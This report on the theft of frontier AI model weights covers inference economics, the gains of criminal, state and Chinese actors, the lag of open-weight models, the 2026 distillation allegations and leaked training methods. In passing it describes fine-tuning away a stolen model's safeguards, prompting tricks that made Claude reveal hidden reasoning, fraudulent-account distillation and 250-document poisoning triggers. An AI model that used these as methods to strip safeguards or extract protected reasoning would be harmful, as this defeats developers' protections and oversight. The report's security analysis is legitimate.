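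Batching uses that idle time. Once a chip has read some of the weights, it can apply them to many conversations before it reads the next ones. Each conversation acts as a separate copy of the model, although they all share one set of weights. Memory limits the number of copies, because each one must store its own data about the conversation so far. Dean's figures imply about 25 gigabytes for a conversation of 20,000 tokens.

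Doubling the number of chips to 112 leaves room for about 160 copies. If the processors then reach 40 per cent utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic, the cost per token falls dramatically:

| | 56 H100s, one copy | 112 H100s, 160 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for each copy | 40 | 28 |
| Tokens per second in total | 40 | about 4,500 |
| Cost per 1,000 tokens | 78 cents | 1.4 cents |

These figures assume that the model uses all its parameters for every token. A model that uses only some of them needs just as much memory but less processing.

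Dean expects the leading company to run 300,000 copies of its model in early 2027, using chips equivalent to 400,000 H100s. Each copy would run at 230 tokens per second, or about 20 times human thinking speed. The company could also trade copies for speed. Dean calculates that a quarter of those chips could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350.

His calculation covers memory but not processing, and the processors may be too slow. At two operations per parameter, the 300,000 copies would need 1.4e21 operations per second. That is 86 per cent of the chips' peak speed, even if they work four times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, each copy would run at less than half the speed he gives.

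A thief would probably have worse chips for inference too. Dean assumes that the company designs its own inference chips, with about twice as much memory per H100e as an H100. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic produces about 40 tokens per second from a model of this size. Running Dean's 300,000 copies at full speed would take about 1.7 million H100s.

### A criminal group, a middle-sized state and China

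The table applies the same assumptions to three actors. The chip counts for the first two are illustrative, while China's is the range of estimates for the end of 2025. The last column shows how long each actor would take to repeat the training of Agent-2 (2e28 FLOP) using all its chips at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Actor | H100e | Copies at 28 tokens per second | Time to repeat Agent-2's training |
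|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 112 | 160 | 14,000 years |
| Middle-sized state | 10,000 | 14,000 | 160 years |
| China | 1 to 2.5 million | 1.4 to 3.6 million | 7.5 to 19 months |

The criminal group could rent its 112 chips for about six months with $1 million, the most that RAND expects this class of attacker to spend on an operation. It could use the model for fraud, hacking or advice on weapons, without the developer's monitoring.

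The actor could probably also remove the model's safeguards. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, says that a thief can train them away, though he cites no particular test. Training on 10 million tokens of examples would take little compute, about 6e20 FLOP, or five hours on 112 H100s at 30 per cent utilisation. Updating every parameter would require some 1,800 chips, because it usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A common shortcut, which needs far less memory, is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them.

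The group's main limits would be expertise and secrecy. It would need engineers who can run one model across more than a dozen servers, and a chip provider that won't look closely at how its chips are used. Making money from the model openly would be hard. Banerjee argues that a thief selling access could not match the developer's prices, because the developer has more chips and more customers to spread its costs over. He thinks another state might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but doubts they would be worth that much if published models are only a few months behind.

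A middle-sized state with 10,000 H100e would have spent about $300 million on chips. The stolen model could help its intelligence services read intercepted messages or look for flaws in foreign software. The state would have enough chips to remove the model's safeguards and adapt it to its own language and needs. It could also repeat GPT-4's training in about two months. But adding the 1e28 FLOP that separates Agent-3 from Agent-2 would take about 80 years, so the state would soon fall behind again.

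Such a state can already pay for access to most American models. Theft would free it from the provider's monitoring and the risk of being cut off, and could also give it unreleased models. According to Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, China's motive to steal unreleased models is growing. China can't test Anthropic's Mythos without stealing it, and AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unpatched software flaws.

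China has enough chips to run the model on a large scale and enough skilled staff to keep training it. But with a tenth of its chips, it could run only 17,000 to 43,000 AI researchers working at Dean's speed. Even with all its chips, it could match Dean's 300,000 only if the higher estimate of its stock is right.

China's AI chips also belong to many companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A theft would therefore save a single Chinese company much more time than it would save the country as a whole. China's entire stock of chips could repeat a run of 1.3e27 FLOP, the outside guess for the largest run of 2026, in two to five weeks. A cluster of 3,000 Blackwell chips, the largest that Unemployment Labs inferred for a Chinese training run, would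 need almost 14 years.

China's government may also hesitate to rely on a stolen model. Lohn notes that the government blocks American AI services and worries about hidden behaviour in AI systems. Researchers have found that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a trigger that changes how a model behaves. A thief can't easily rule out that the developer planted such a trigger.

### How fast do stolen weights lose value?

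An actor trying to catch up with the leading developers can gain at most as much time from a theft as it is behind them. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind American ones. If copying the file takes two months and getting it to run takes another month, China gains about three months. Sella Nevo suggests in the interview that a theft could give an attacker years of advantage, but that would require the attacker to be years behind, in which case it could already gain much of that time by downloading a published model.

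The danger of misuse lasts longer. As Nevo points out, a model that can help someone do something terrible is just as dangerous after its developer releases a better one. Hacking is an intermediate case, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws that the stolen one would exploit. Lohn warns that patches often reach systems slowly, and that attackers can study a published patch to learn how to break into systems that don't have it yet. An old model could therefore remain useful to hackers for some time.

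A model that speeds up AI research can help whoever steals it build the next one. Banerjee thinks theft is most valuable in this case, especially if the developer uses the model only internally. In his example, a model makes research five times as fast, and a lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor.

The fivefold increase depends on how many chips the thief has. Heim says that a country with ten times as many chips as its competitor can run ten times as many AI "employees" and more of the experiments they propose. A country with a tenth of the owner's chips would therefore gain much less from the same weights. The owner would also be using the model, so the thief might only stop falling further behind.

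### China after the theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027* shows both effects. In Dean's security forecast, China is about six months behind when it steals Agent-2 in early 2027. In the scenario, China is then two or three months behind for the rest of the year, so it gains three or four months from the theft.

The stolen model keeps China competitive but doesn't let it catch up, because OpenBrain's research is by then four times as fast as it would be without AI, and ten times as fast in the second quarter. A two-month gap soon equals eight to twenty months of progress without AI. By December, AI makes DeepCent's research 200 times as fast, and OpenBrain's 1,000 times as fast in the security forecast and 2,000 times as fast in the compute forecast.

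Even this depends on China having many chips under one organisation. Dean gives OpenBrain an average of 7 million H100e in early 2027, and 1.4 million of these are used for research: 6 per cent of the total run AI researchers and 14 per cent run their experiments. In his forecast, China's 13 per cent of the world's chips would be roughly 6 million H100e. A single national project with that many could match OpenBrain's research and still have most of its chips left for training and other work.

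If China has only 5 per cent of the world's chips, the lower estimate, it would have a little over 2 million. Matching OpenBrain's research would then take about 60 per cent of the country's chips, even if they were as good for inference as OpenBrain's. If they were ordinary H100s, running the AI researchers alone would take 1.7 million of them, leaving little for experiments. Chinese-made chips would probably do worse. Heim thinks the American controls on high-bandwidth memory restrict running models more than training them, because running them needs more memory.

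China's actual chips are split among many companies. With them, it could still learn a great deal from a stolen Agent-2 and give its best researchers a powerful assistant, but it probably could not run enough copies and experiments to stay within three months of OpenBrain.

### Does heavier use of inference make stolen weights less valuable?

Reasoning models do better on many problems when given more time. Heim gives the example of a model that used to answer in one second and now takes ten. It occupies the chips for ten times as long, so the same chips can serve only a tenth as many users. He concludes that controls on chip exports matter more than before. He still considers the theft of weights a serious threat, because it lets a country skip the training that the controls are meant to prevent.

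In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, claimed that rapid growth in inference would lower the importance of securing weights. By October, he had revised the paper, retitled *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, to say only that it would "somewhat" lower it.

He imagines that training compute stops growing at about the level of GPT-5 while the inference used for each task grows 100-fold. If developing a model costs $1 billion and running it for a year costs another $1 billion, stealing the weights saves half of the total. If running it for a year costs $100 billion instead, theft saves only about 1 per cent.

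The costs have not shifted this far. In the first half of 2026, serving users took at most about a third of Anthropic's computing budget. As long as most of the cost comes before a model reaches customers, an actor who steals the weights avoids most of it.

The argument is also weakest for actors who need the model least often. Ord acknowledges that someone who wants help with a single weapon can spend heavily on that one problem. Even at 78 cents per 1,000 tokens, the price of running one copy on 56 chips, 10 million tokens of reasoning would cost $7,800. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an online essay, argues that terrorist groups would struggle to pay for much output from a very expensive model. That would be true if they needed thousands of copies, but they might be able to afford one long attempt.

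The same essay raises the objection that if developers rely on longer reasoning instead of larger models, the weight files will be smaller and easier to steal. Dean expects the best model to shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion by the end of 2027. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller model would fill one terabyte and fit on 12 H100s. Methods for running models also improve. Heim illustrates this with a task that once took 500 chip-hours and now takes 100.

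Ord also describes a case in which more inference makes weights more valuable. A developer can let a model reason at length, then train a new model to give the same answers without the long reasoning. Anyone who steals the new weights gets the benefit of that computation without having to do it.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero's network to predict the results of the program's own search through possible moves. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, the finished program scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, while the best human players scored in the low 3,000s. Anyone who stole the network would have had a professional-level player that needed hardly any computing power, and could have made it superhuman by adding a search program and enough chips.

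## How close can a rival come without theft or the largest computers?

A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would be only about five to ten months behind if it used equally good methods. The compute needed to match any given model falls every year, and a follower can catch up faster by training on the leader's outputs or hiring its researchers. In 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. Passing the leader is much harder, because a follower can't train on outputs that the leader doesn't release.

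### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

According to Epoch AI, the computing power that a dollar buys in chips grows 1.49 times each year. Its central estimate is that better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a gain known as algorithmic efficiency. Together, these make a fixed capability about 4.5 times cheaper each year, so it costs a tenth as much after roughly a year and a half.

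A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $100 million to match 18 months from now. But the cost of a frontier run grows 3.5-fold a year, so by then the leader would be spending about $6.5 billion on its newest model. A follower with a fixed budget can eventually afford each capability, but must wait longer for each new one.

The gain from chips is also uneven. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese developers can't freely buy the newest chips, so they benefit less from falling prices, and the saving in compute matters more to them than the saving in dollars.

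Estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency differ widely because they measure different things. The threefold figure comes from tracking how much compute a model needs to predict text with a given accuracy, which falls mostly because of better pre-training. Estimates of about sixfold compare training compute with benchmark scores, so they also capture better post-training. The highest estimates, 16- to 60-fold a year, are based on how little compute a later model needed to match a score that another model had reached first. Catching up is easier than leading because a follower already knows that the score is possible and may be able to train on the first model's outputs.

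The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters. The last column gives the lag of a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute, assuming both increase their compute fivefold a year and use the same methods.

| Efficiency gain per year | Cost falls tenfold in | Compute needed falls tenfold in | Rival's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 18 months | 25 months | 10 months |
| 6× | 13 months | 15 months | 8 months |
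| 16× | 9 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 60× | 6 months | 7 months | 5 months |

If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and its efficiency threefold, its training becomes 15 times as effective each year. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is then about ten months behind. If the rival's compute doesn't grow, the compute gap widens from tenfold to fiftyfold within a year.

The highest rates can't hold for long. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 had fallen threefold a year since its release, it would be about 3e23 FLOP in December 2026, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-3. At 16-fold a year, it would be only 6e20 FLOP, which 112 H100s could perform in five hours. That is implausibly little compute for a model with GPT-4's breadth of knowledge. Rates of 16-fold and above probably describe the first months after a capability appears, when followers find the easiest savings,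 so they are more useful for predicting a lag of a few months than for predicting what a small developer will be able to train in 2030.

### How many models will pass a fixed threshold?

As compute gets cheaper, more developers can afford a training run of a given size. A run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, which costs roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Three years of chip improvement at the current rate would cut that to about $42 million.

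Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 notable models will have passed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A model is notable if, for example, it set a record, had many users or received many citations. The projection starts with the largest training run of each year, whose size depends on spending, chip prices and run length. It then assumes that the compute used for other models will be distributed below that maximum much as it was from 2010 to 2024, and samples models from that distribution.

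Epoch's three scenarios differ in how much developers spend, how many models they publish, and how many of those come within a factor of ten of the largest run:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
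| Models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The conservative scenario's spending already looks too low. The loans for about a gigawatt of Anthropic's TPU systems exceed $30 billion, so a single run that used a whole gigawatt site would pass the scenario's figure for 2030. Epoch lowered the spending in its other two scenarios after finding that the original versions needed an unreasonable amount of electricity.

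In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast 45 to 148 models above 1e26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. There were two when they wrote in April 2025. They start with all the compute used for AI and assume that it grows about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is an average of 3.4, based on Dean's forecast, and 6.3, the past growth rate of training compute in Epoch's data, with three times as much weight on the first. They admit this weighting is subjective.

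They then assign 40 per cent of the compute to training released models, falling to 30 per cent from 2027, and divide that share among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run used about 90 per cent of all training compute. They then fill each size class with randomly drawn models until its compute is used up. The 40 per cent figure comes from Dean and is probably too high, since OpenAI's final training runs made up only about 7 per cent of its compute spending in 2024. That would make the forecast too high, unless other errors offset it.

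The two forecasts agree fairly well. Assuming steady growth between its two dates, Epoch's forecast implies about 120 models at the end of 2028, which is above Kumar and Manning's median but within their range. But both forecasts use Epoch's database, so their agreement is weak evidence about models that the database leaves out. Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 1e23 FLOP, but counted only 156 as notable. It also counts each base model only once, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 reasoning model built on it are a single entry.

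If the largest training run of 2030 takes 2e29 FLOP, as Epoch projected in 2024, a model that just passes 1e26 FLOP will have used about 1/2,000 as much compute. Over 200 models above 1e26 FLOP would therefore not mean over 200 rivals at the frontier.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run better shows how many models are close to the lead. Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028 to be within a factor of ten of the largest run. This number stays steady because the threshold rises as fast as spending and chip performance. The number changes only if the field becomes more or less concentrated, and few developers can keep up with spending that grows 3.5-fold a year.

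The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, and Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 models to exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. A regulator that wants to oversee only the leading developers would have to keep raising the threshold. But a fixed threshold makes sense if the concern is a particular danger, such as help with building a weapon, because a model doesn't become safer when a larger one appears. Better algorithms would then justify lowering the threshold, since later models can reach the same capability with less compute.

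### What the open-weight lag measures

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by four months. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Lohn similarly estimates that Chinese models are about half a year behind American ones. Anyone with enough chips can download and run an open-weight model, so the lag is also roughly how long a capability stays exclusive after a closed model first offers it.

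Epoch AI measures progress at the frontier with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so four months of progress is a little under five points. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, and at that pace the same gain would take more than nine months. A lag in months can therefore shrink because followers have improved, but it can also grow because leaders have slowed down, so forecasters should also look at the difference in scores.

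The lag is shorter than differences in computing power might suggest. In mid-2025, the largest Chinese run in Epoch's list had used 3.6e25 FLOP, about a fourteenth of Grok 4's total. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, that gap amounts to almost a year. However, many of the best American models used far less compute than Grok 4. A model trained with three times GPT-4's compute would have used less than twice as much as the largest Chinese run, a gap of only two or three months.

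Benchmarks also miss much of the leader's advantage. A developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and may never release its most capable models. The gap between two companies can therefore be several months longer than the gap between their public models. Benchmarks tend to use short tasks with clear answers. A follower can train for these tasks, sometimes on a leading model's answers, without matching that model on long projects where one early mistake can ruin the result.

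Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, made a similar point in an April 2026 memo. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he wrote that copying lets foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. Even if a foreign model does match an American one, its owner may lack the chips to serve many users or run many AI researchers.

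### How distillation works

Distillation lets a developer learn from a stronger model without having its weights. The stronger model is called the teacher and the model in training is called the student. The process usually has five steps:

1. The developer gets access to the teacher, as a paying customer or through disguised accounts.
2. It writes prompts for the skills it wants, such as fixing software bugs, with many variations of each.
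3. It collects the teacher's answers, with the reasoning behind them where possible, and throws out the poor ones.
4. It trains the student to predict the answers one token at a time. This works like pre-training, but on much less text, all of it chosen to teach particular skills.
5. It can then improve the student through reinforcement learning, with the teacher writing tasks or grading the student's attempts.

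Distillation is a normal way to make smaller and cheaper models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that leading companies routinely distil their own models for customers. The dispute is about companies that distil someone else's model against the owner's terms.

The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because it shows a student how to reach an answer, so providers try to hide it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek got around this by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to write out the steps that could have led to it. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Alibaba added an instruction to every request that made Claude display its reasoning before the answer, and used the results to train its Qwen models.

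Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers reach it through resellers. The resellers spread requests over many accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests.

Some developers also use their own customers' questions. According to Infobae, Anthropic claims that Moonshot AI secretly forwarded about 300,000 customer queries to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. This would give Moonshot realistic questions that its staff didn't have to write.

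### The allegations of 2026

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They say that the Chinese government was probably aware of this and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

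According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), Moonshot is said to have used "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The article also reports that by mid-2026, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its models to reason.

NSA, CISA and FBI make a dating error in their account of DeepSeek. They list models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Grok 4, released in July 2025, and GPT-5, released that August. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, so neither model can have helped to train the original version, though later versions of DeepSeek's models could have used them. The error doesn't refute the general accusation, but it is a reason not to treat every claim in the list as established.

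Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. An exchange is one request and the answer to it:

| Disclosed in | Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | not stated | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | not stated | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | not stated | over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million |
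| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | June to July | over 3.4 million |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. The June figure comes from a letter to two US senators, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic wrote that Alibaba's operators had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to copy skills such as software engineering and long tasks. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that Anthropic also claimed distillation would help China sooner reach the abilities of Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model.

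Anthropic says it identified the companies behind the earlier campaigns from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and the infrastructure they used. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This is stronger evidence than two models giving similar answers. But outsiders can't examine the logs, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. Its letter asked Congress to penalise the Chinese developers and to close gaps in the export controls.

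The Chinese replies have mostly disputed the motive behind the accusations. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic's September report later named SenseTime as one of seven Chinese companies that had distilled Claude. Alibaba did not respond to requests for comment in June or, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), immediately after the September report. China's government has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to hold back Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier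 AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

Tian is right that the practice is common, and not only among Chinese companies. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models. But this is not a defense against the specific charge that Chinese companies used fake accounts to get around a ban.

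### How much compute does distillation save?

The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that distillation significantly shortens development and lowers its cost. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but Anthropic couldn't say precisely how large they were, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

The training step takes little compute. If the 28.8 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would contain about 58 billion tokens. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on them would take 3.5e22 FLOP, about 0.2 per cent of the compute needed to pre-train the same model on 30 trillion tokens. Even if the exchanges were ten times as long, the figure would be only 2 per cent.

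Distillation can't replace pre-training. The student has to be a capable model before it can learn much from the teacher's answers, and 58 billion tokens of answers are no substitute for trillions of tokens of general text. The follower therefore still has to pay for pre-training or start from someone else's open-weight model.

Distillation saves the most compute in the later stages of training. If reinforcement learning takes half of a run's compute and distillation replaces all of it, the follower needs half as much compute for the run, a saving equal to about five months of growth at a fivefold annual rate. The real saving on the run is probably smaller, because Chinese developers still do reinforcement learning of their own. They may save more on research, because a follower can train on the results of the teacher's reinforcement learning without first finding out which tasks, graders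 and settings work.

The savings also depend on how developers count their costs. DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $5.6 million for V3, which NSA, CISA and FBI call misleading because it leaves out the cost of obtaining distilled data. Even without distillation, the figure would be a poor measure of total cost, because final training runs account for only a minority of developers' spending on research compute.

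Export controls on chips can limit how good a distilled model becomes, but they do little to stop a company from collecting answers from a provider's model. The provider's chips produce the answers, and a small cluster can train a student model on them. The follower does need many chips to pre-train the student and to continue with reinforcement learning. Anthropic is therefore only partly right to argue that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because extracting capabilities on a large scale requires advanced chips.

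### Can a distiller pass the leader?

A student that only imitates a teacher will usually stay a little worse than the teacher, and it can't start learning until the teacher is available. The shortest possible lag is the time it takes to collect the teacher's answers, train on them and release the result, which can be very short. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. A follower that repeats this with every release can stay a few months behind for as long as it can get access.

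A follower could pass the leader in particular areas by learning from several teachers. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies try to copy the best features of each American model. A student that learned coding from one teacher and mathematics from another might have a better mix of skills than either, though it would still be learning skills that existing models already have.

To surpass its teacher, a student model needs another source of improvement. Reinforcement learning can provide one where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, because the student can then find solutions that no teacher showed it. A follower could begin with distillation and continue with reinforcement learning, but it would then be competing with the leader on chips and methods. Saving a few months at the start won't make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power,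 so the follower would need a better method or a leader that slowed down.

The leader can also keep its best model private and use it to speed up its own research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. A rival can then distil only the weaker models on sale, which makes distillation least effective when falling behind matters most. But the leader also loses the revenue it would earn from a release, so a company that has to pay for its datacentres can't hold back every model for long.

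Providers can make their models harder to distill. The agencies recommend checking customers' identities, looking for accounts that run at full capacity day and night, and sharing information about suspicious traffic. They also suggest giving suspected distillers less detailed reasoning or quietly switching them to weaker models, according to Help Net Security. An honest business that a provider wrongly suspected could then get worse answers without knowing why.

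These defences probably slow distillation more than they stop it. According to Infobae, Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, found the model too well defended and turned to an older one. But the agencies say Moonshot got a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Martindale adds that developers can buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to detect because the original users may be genuine.

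### Leaked insights and hired researchers

Distillation copies what a model can do but reveals little about how its developer trained it. A rival can learn about the training methods from publications, leaks and people who change jobs. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights treats some of these channels as security failures. But a researcher can lawfully move to a competitor and use general skills there, even where taking documents would be a crime.

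The calculation behind the table of lags gives a rough value for this knowledge. Suppose a rival learns of every efficiency improvement six months after the leader. This delay puts the rival about two and a half months further behind if methods improve threefold a year, and a little over three months if they improve sixfold. A steady flow of leaks that removed the delay would help a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute, but its smaller stock of chips would still leave it eight to ten months behind.

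This may understate the value of experienced people, because it counts only the compute saved in the final run. Final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. Much of the rest goes on experiments, many of which fail. A researcher who knows which ideas failed can save a new employer from repeating them, and papers rarely report such failures. If that knowledge let a rival skip half of the other research computing, its total spending on research computing would fall by 45 per cent.

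Insights also stay useful longer than a copied model. Stolen weights or distilled answers help a rival match one generation of models, while a better training method can improve every model the rival trains afterwards. The advantage over other developers ends once everyone knows the method or somebody finds a better one.

How much a rival gains from a leaked method depends on its own staff and computers. Some methods work only with particular chips or software, and a small company may be unable to test a technique that matters mainly in very large training runs. A rival with skilled engineers and a large cluster can gain the most, because it may be able to use the method within weeks.
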